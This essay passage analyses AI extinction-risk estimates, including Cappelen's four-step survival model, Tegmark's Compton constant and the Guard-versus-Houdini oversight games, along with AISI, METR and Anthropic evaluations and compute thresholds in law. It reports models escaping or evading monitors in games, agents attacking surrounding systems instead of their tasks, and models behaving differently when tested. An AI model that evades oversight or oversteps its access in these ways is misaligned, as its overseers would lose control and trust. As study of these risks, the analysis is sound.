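- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying us.
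- **Oversight:** some AI systems would destroy us, but people reliably detect and disable them.

AI destroys humanity only if all four ways to survive fail. To estimate the probability of that, one multiplies the chance that technical barriers fail by the chance that a ban fails given that the barriers have failed, and so on for the other two. If each way to survive has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. The table gives the examples that Cappelen and colleagues work through.

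| View | Technical plateau works | Cultural plateau works | Alignment works | Oversight works | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Trusts alignment most | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Trusts a ban most | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

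Small disagreements about each step add up to enormous ones about the total. The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. (The paper says that the optimist's chance of *survival* is 6,561 times higher, but it is only about three times higher, 99.99% against 34%.)

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. Suppose someone gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of saving us. Extremely powerful AI then has a 20% chance of appearing, so they must be at least 75% confident in alignment or oversight to keep the total risk at or below 5%. The arithmetic is correct and is a useful challenge to anyone who dismisses the danger. But a sceptic who is 95% confident that the science will fail doesn't need any confidence in alignment to keep the risk that low.

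The 5% also covers a few thousand years, and its definition of destruction includes near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It is therefore not directly comparable to AI Impacts' 5% or Hubinger's 10%.

The result depends heavily on whether the four failures tend to occur together. Suppose controlling AI is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each way to survive fails 20% of the time if control is easy and 80% of the time if it is hard. Each then fails half the time on average, as the moderate optimist believes. But the chance that all four fail is half of 0.2⁴ plus half of 0.8⁴, or 20.6%, which is more than three times the 6.25% for independent failures.

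This is because each failure makes the hard world more likely. After technical barriers have failed, the chance that a ban fails rises from 50% to 68%. If the ban fails too, the chance that alignment fails is 76%, and if alignment also fails, the chance that oversight fails is 79%. Cappelen and colleagues' method allows for this because each chance is conditional on the earlier failures. Someone who instead estimates the four chances separately and multiplies them will get a figure that is too low. Cappelen and colleagues say that some of the same obstacles, such as conflict between people and AI systems, threaten both alignment and oversight.

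Failures can also make later success more likely. A serious accident might frighten governments into a ban they would otherwise have rejected, and Cappelen and colleagues consider this one of the more plausible ways a ban could come about. In that case, simply multiplying the probabilities of failure would overstate the risk.

The number of steps is also a choice, so someone who wants a low total can keep adding them. If the moderate optimist adds a fifth way to survive, such as a rescue nobody has thought of, and gives it a 50% chance, the total falls from 6.25% to about 3%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a different chain of four probabilities and reaches less than 0.01% for an outlook like LeCun's, though it warns readers not to attribute the inputs to him. The calculation is most useful for finding where two people disagree, for example over whether a ban could hold.

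### The Compton constant

Before the first nuclear test, Trinity, in July 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. In a well-known story, Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the American bomb project, allowed the work to continue because the calculated risk was tiny. Sources disagree on the figure. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) gives less than 3 in 100,000 and calls the story apocryphal. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) gives slightly less than one in three million, from an interview that Compton gave to the writer Pearl Buck in 1959. The figure usually quoted from that interview is three in a million, so the newspaper probably put the three in the wrong part of the fraction. The highest of these figures is 90 times the lowest.

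According to Buck, three in a million was also the greatest risk Compton would accept, and the calculated probability was just below that. In their surviving report, from 1946, the physicists argued instead that burning air would radiate heat away faster than fusion could supply it, so the fire would go out. If their confidence rested on this argument, the three-in-a-million figure added little to it.

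In 2025, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and three of his students at MIT proposed a similar calculation for AI. They define the Compton constant as the probability that humans lose control of a superintelligent AI. Tegmark told The Guardian that he had calculated it to be 90%.

The students' paper contains a model of oversight in which a weaker AI, the Guard, tries to control a stronger one, the Houdini. It doesn't offer 90% as its estimate. Engels and colleagues had language models play both parts in four games. In one, the Houdini hid a flaw in a computer program and the Guard looked for it. In another, a narrator described how an AI tried to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tried to stop it. The other two were a debate before a judge and the party game Mafia.

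Engels and colleagues rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which the gap between two ratings gives each side's chance of winning. Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance. The weaker side's chance falls to 24% with a gap of 200 points, 9% with 400 and 1% with 800. They then estimated how much better a model becomes at guarding or escaping as its general ability rises. Finally, they modelled a chain in which a trusted AI oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees the next. Every link must hold, so the chances multiply. Three links that each hold 90% of the time give a 73% chance of control.

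With a 400-point gap in general ability, the best chain kept control 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the code game and 9.4% in the escape game. It failed about 90% of the time in the last two, which may be the source of Tegmark's figure. Even the Debate result is poor, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time.

Several assumptions carry this result. The 400-point gap is a choice, and a smaller one would give a much lower risk. The model also assumes that:

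- simple games resemble the control of a real superintelligence;
- trends among the language models of 2025 continue far beyond them;
- a chatbot's popularity with users, which determined the ratings of general ability, measures its intelligence;
- one link in the chain can fail without making the others more likely to fail.

Engels and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and say that their method could estimate the real risk only with more realistic tests.

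The researchers also instructed the AI in the games to try to escape, so the result concerns only what Cappelen and colleagues call oversight, not whether anyone will build a superintelligence or whether it would want to escape. If the moderate optimist accepts that oversight fails 90% of the time and changes no other estimate, the chance of destruction rises from 6.25% to 11.25%. A 90% Compton constant is thus compatible with a p(doom) near 10%. The Guardian called it a 90% chance of an existential threat, which leaves out the other three steps.

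The paper also accounts for repeated risk, as any serious estimate would need to. If people face the same risk of losing control many times, they are likely to lose it eventually, even if the risk is small each time. With a 10% risk each time, the chance of still being in control falls below half after seven occasions. With a 1% risk, it falls below half after 69. The overall risk therefore depends as much on how often companies take the risk as on how large it is each time.

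### From a number to a decision

Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate the Compton constant themselves. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he told The Guardian. He thinks agreement on a figure among several companies would create the "political will" for international safety rules. Other industries work to numerical limits. Engels and colleagues cite American standards of less than one fatality per 100,000 hours of flight and less than one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation.

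Those limits are credible because engineers can test parts and count failures. For superintelligence, companies would first have to agree on a method, and each would benefit from one that gives a low figure. Agreement could also come from copying, as it probably did among Kauk's language models. A government would still have to decide how much risk is too much. *The Economics of p(doom)* treats this as a separate question, asking what chance of doom a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth. In Buck's story, Compton had both an estimate of the risk and a limit, but neither companies nor governments have accepted any proposed limit for AI.

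Shendruk argues that p(doom) sounds scientific and gives authority to a wild claim that has no data behind it. Bareis and colleagues make a similar criticism of calculations in academic papers. The criticism is fair. Experts' estimates range from zero to 99%, and a question's format can change the public's estimates by a factor of 750,000, so a figure such as 10% can't be a measurement.

Grace replies that nobody can avoid guessing. A government that speeds up or slows down a technology is betting on how large its benefits and harms will be, even if it doesn't state the odds. A minister who rejects a safety law because the danger is "too speculative" has judged the probability to be low enough to ignore. Asking for a number lets others challenge that judgement. Asking for numbers also helped correct the mistaken belief, once commonly voiced, that nobody who worked in AI was worried about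 extinction.

This defence justifies only rough numbers. A listener learns more from "Somewhere between 1% and 20% this century, mostly because I doubt that a ban would hold" than from "7%", even though the estimate is less precise. Someone who can't narrow the range at all should be free to say so. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), writes that he doesn't know how worried to be. Given the stakes, he considers this a reason for more people to study the question, and he has joined the advisory panel of a new institute that does.

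The physicist Michael Nielsen takes the danger seriously but has a different objection to p(doom). In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he argues that the outcome depends on what people choose to do, yet he had heard employees of AI companies cite their p(doom) as if no one could change it. He calls the term a "conceptual hazard" that is useful mainly for marketing.

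A single estimate does encourage this fatalism, but separate estimates with and without a policy can counter it. If Williams had given his 70% for a world without regulation and, say, 20% for a world with it, the difference would be an argument for regulation. Gowers recounts a similar argument by Jacob Tsimerman, the institute's founder, that lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average, whether the total risk is 2% or 40%. The weak point is the 0.1, because nobody knows how to measure how much a research institute or a law would change the risk.

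## Tests of AI models and legal thresholds as evidence of danger

A p(doom) is a guess about the future, whereas a model evaluation measures a system that already exists. Using an evaluation as evidence of danger still takes several steps. Testers choose a task, run the model and record a score. Someone compares the score with a threshold and infers a risk, and a company, journalist or campaigner then presents that risk to the public. Every step can go wrong, and the later ones depend more on judgement.

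### Breaking into a simulated company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, to find out whether AI models could break into it without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models in its title succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

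The Zero Energy task was much harder than AISI's earlier ones. The Last Ones, another simulated network, had weak defences and a way in that its designers had planted. AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete them all, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Zero Energy was more like a real company's network, with stronger security and no planted way in. But nobody was defending it during the attacks, and a real security team might have noticed the intruder and shut it out. A configuration mistake also gave the models extra access at the start.

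GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 75% would do that only about 3% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Constantin (2026) put the time of the fastest run in the headline, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. It took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, but the median was 15.4 hours and $168. The fastest run matters to an attacker who can afford many attempts, but it doesn't represent the model's usual performance.

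On 1 September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own threshold, a level it had never given a model before. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. The official wording uses terms such as "many", "hardened" and "novel", so no test score automatically determines the rating.

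OpenAI's test results also needed interpreting. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 recently disclosed flaws. The model scored 39% on that version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on a company blog. Memorised answers could explain the drop, but the newer flaws may also have been harder. OpenAI also gave weight to expert-led tests in which the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system.

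Evidence for the "Critical" rating no longer comes only from OpenAI. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security firm that worked with OpenAI, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI said its results supported the rating for both Astra models. However, these tests cover a small part of the world's critical systems.

Inferring a risk to the public from this ability is a bigger step. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, and it warns in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on. The results are more relevant to what could happen if somebody stole the model, got round the safeguards or lost control of it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing the rating, saying that its safeguards made the risk of severe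 harm small enough. The threshold triggered delays and extra protection but did not prevent the release.

### Twenty-seven hours of work

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI agents, publishes the best-known measure of how fast AI is improving, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

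The 27 hours are how long the tasks would take a person, and the model may need far less time. It fails half of the tasks of that length. The tasks are mostly in software, with answers that a computer can check. METR also tried tasks that require judgement, which Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes second-hand. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

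The horizons are less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete tasks. A plausible systematic error could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. With an error of that size, a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. But if horizons double every 3.6 months, the same error shifts the date at which models reach any given horizon by only about four months.

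A larger problem is that the tasks may not resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on METR's measure with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the forecast horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap is good evidence against reading METR's chart as a measure of everything an AI researcher does, but weaker evidence about what models can do, since employees choose which tasks to hand over and may keep the difficult ones.

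Many people nonetheless share the chart as a forecast for the whole economy. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes posts suggesting that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. The chart doesn't show that progress on software tasks with checkable answers extends to work in general, or that employers will use models for whatever work the models can do.

METR's other big result that month was treated similarly. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. The summary of ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) turned this into "twice as quickly as last year", with no range. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combined the estimate with METR's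 guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, then moved their forecasts for a "superhuman AI researcher" to 2027. They use the term for AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. Readers also can't easily check the estimate that the modelling started from. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. That may be a fair reason, but the public has to trust METR's reading of data that METR thought open to several interpretations.

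### Why passing proves less than failing

A model passes a test for dangerous abilities if it doesn't do the dangerous thing, so GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes on Zero Energy count as failures from a safety point of view. Such a failure is strong evidence of the ability, because a model that has broken into a network has shown that it can break into that network. A pass doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability, because it has many other possible explanations.

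When a model fails a test, the testers may have stopped too soon. Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, there was a 34% chance that the first three attempts would all fail, and if AISI had stopped there, it might have concluded that the model could not do the task. Testers also usually limit how much computing power a model may use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that raising the limit changed how capable models appeared, how difficult a task they could solve and how fast the whole field seemed to be moving. Models may also act differently during tests, a possibility that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limits of its own assessment.

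Failing results can mislead too. A model may have seen the answers, or a mistake in the set-up may have made the task easier, as it did to some extent in Zero Energy. But testers can read the record of the model's successful attempt, find the mistake and run the test again. Mistakes are harder to find after a pass, because there is no successful attempt to examine.

Anthropic had this difficulty when it searched its records for cases in which Claude had reached real computer systems during hacking tests. The outside partner that built the tests had told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left Claude connected. The first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but missed a fourth, which turned up in August while Anthropic was preparing transcripts for METR. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a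 second search, of about 481 million transcripts, which found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The second result is much more reassuring than the first, mainly because the search was much wider.

The asymmetry is even greater for tests of what a model tends to do. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the company tested whether models would attack surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56% of the tests, and GPT-6 Astra tried to in none. This shows that the older model had a serious problem. It also suggests that the newer one is better behaved, but it can't show what GPT-6 Astra would do in situations nobody thought to simulate.

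Tests that could show a model to be harmless are also running out. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) says that most benchmarks stop being informative within years or even months because models solve nearly everything in them. In June 2026, METR used 38 of its hardest software tasks to test Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities (METR, 2026). METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on trends in earlier models and on information from Anthropic.

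Harder tests cost more. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two specialists attempt each task would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of designing the tasks. If time horizons keep doubling every few months, testers would soon have to do this again.

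### A company's verdict on itself

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic tries to draw a conclusion about danger from many tests at once. One of the risks it covers is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had put the risk that misaligned models would contribute to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". The 2026 report raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is notes in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

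METR reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but unlike Anthropic, they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

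"Outside experts agree that the risk is low" and "outside experts find Anthropic's evidence far from adequate" are both accurate summaries of this review, but they leave out what matters most for the future. If the models are safe mainly because they can't yet do enough damage, each gain in capability weakens that reason, and Anthropic would need better evidence about what its models are inclined to do.

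The review was also fairly brief, and Jurkovic and colleagues based it entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing, and the conclusions stayed the same. That is reason to put some trust in this review, but there is less reason to trust a system in which the company under review can block publication.

A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from models doing AI research was low as of mid-July. But METR considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic had revised its threshold for automated research since its previous risk report. Such a revision can be sensible, because a threshold written for older models may measure the wrong thing.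 But Anthropic itself wrote the threshold, changed it, ran the tests and decided whether its models had crossed it.

### Computing power in law

Legislators have mostly avoided these arguments by using training computation, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which is easier to measure. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, which puts it under stricter rules. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. SB 53 also counts computation used for later fine-tuning, and applies its strictest requirements only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

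Training computation has practical advantages as a threshold because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and a model's poor test performance can't distort it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, calls it a useful proxy for capability. But it becomes a less reliable proxy as algorithms improve, because a better-designed model can do the same work with less computation.

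When California's legislature debated SB 1047 in 2024, 10²⁶ operations was more than any known model had used, and lawmakers expected the dangerous abilities to appear above that threshold. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer, including some that advanced the frontier.

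SB 53 may well still cover Anthropic, because the law applies to any developer that has trained at least one model above the threshold, and Anthropic's largest models may qualify. A reader made this point in reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post that treated the disclosure as very bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. But the law's main duties apply only to models above the threshold, so a developer need not report a safety incident to the state if the model involved was below it, however capable.

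The EU's lower threshold covers more models, and the European Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds. But the threshold has the same weakness. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, performance that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year, and the number needed would fall below the EU's threshold after about 15 months.

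The number of models above a fixed threshold keeps growing because computing power gets cheaper. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) expected between 103 and 306 models to exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. This forecast may be too high, because Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Claude models' training computation had typically been too high. If regulators raise the threshold to spare ordinary models, they will miss more efficient but dangerous models, and if they lower it, they will have to supervise many harmless ones.

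In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a different measure, pretraining loss, which records how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies could agree on common limits based partly on loss, and promise not to cross each one until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. Loss follows capability more closely than computation does, because it also falls when algorithms improve. But it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems, so a company could stay within the limit and still build a much more capable system. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned of drawbacks.

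A law could instead use computation only to decide which models need testing, and let the test results determine the stricter duties. This would suit a measure that is easy to calculate but imprecise. However, the law would then depend on evaluations, and METR and AISI have had difficulty using those to set an upper limit.

### What people do with the results

The same few results support very different conclusions, depending on who is using them.

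| User | Evidence | Conclusion | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Critical" rating, plus tests of safeguards | GPT-6 Astra is safe enough to release | Passing safeguard tests can't rule out attacks nobody has tried |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | Zero Energy | Organisations should reassess their defences now | The simulated network had no active defenders |
| Lifland and colleagues | METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic | AI may surpass human AI researchers in 2027 | A wide range, and evidence the public can't see |
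| Naam | Data on real work inside OpenAI and Google | Influential forecasts greatly overstate AI's abilities | Employees choose which work to give to AI |

OpenAI's use of the rating shows how it can justify both restriction and release. The company delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities, then cited its safeguards as the reason it could sell the rest. In OpenAI's tests, the model refused 91.5% of disallowed requests designed to get round its safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters and monitors would have to catch the remaining 8.5%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also admits that the new model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, which suggests the document is not pure advertising.

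The British recommendation requires the least evidence. A company that improves its security because of Zero Energy loses little if AISI's network turns out to be unrealistically easy to attack. A government would need to know much more before banning the model, including how well the safeguards work and whether other developers are about to release something similar.

Critics who treat extinction warnings as a sales pitch can also treat a label like "Critical" as one, since businesses pay for powerful tools. But results from AISI, a government body with no model to sell, make it hard to argue that OpenAI made up the ability. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected Zero Energy to hold out much longer. Accurate claims can still be good advertising, so confirming the rating doesn't show why OpenAI publicised it.

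Sceptics can also cite low risk ratings as evidence that AI is safe, and METR's reviews give them some support. But the ratings apply to particular models at a particular time. METR's November review covered models from mid-July, and the company had released a more capable one within days of the review's publication.

### From a dangerous ability to extinction

None of these tests measures the risk of extinction. Zero Energy showed that two models could take over a well-protected network that nobody was watching. For hacking to end in extinction, a model or its user would have to want something that drastic, get past people who were trying to stop it, and do damage that nobody could contain or repair. Each of these conditions needs its own evidence. Even legal definitions of catastrophe, such as SB 53's, fall far short of extinction.

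Dangerous abilities are closer to a necessary condition for extinction than a sufficient one. A model that can't hack, deceive people or do research can't take control by those means, whatever its goals are. This is why METR could call the present risk low while doubting Anthropic's evidence on misalignment. But the case for safety then depends on the weaker kind of result, a finding that models lack dangerous abilities, and models are increasingly able to solve the tests.

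The ability to do AI research would not kill anyone directly, but it could quickly lead to systems with abilities that no one has tested, as I. J. Good argued in 1965. A test that shows rapid progress towards automated research is therefore better evidence for this route to catastrophe than a hacking test. It does not show what goals the resulting systems would have or whether people could control them.

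Cappelen and colleagues' four ways to survive help show how much a capability test should change someone's mind. Their moderate optimist gives each way a 50% chance, which puts the probability of destruction at 6.25%. If the 2026 results convinced this optimist that technical barriers have only a 20% chance of stopping progress, the probability of destruction would rise to 10%. That increase is substantial, but the other three estimates would stay the same, because a hacking score has little to do with whether a ban would hold or whether a powerful AI would be friendly.

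Tests of single models also provide almost no evidence about Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock brings it down. A model could pass every test for hacking, weapons and deception and still contribute to this weakening. To measure this risk, researchers would have to test institutions as well as models, for example by checking how long a hospital or bank can keep working when its computers fail.
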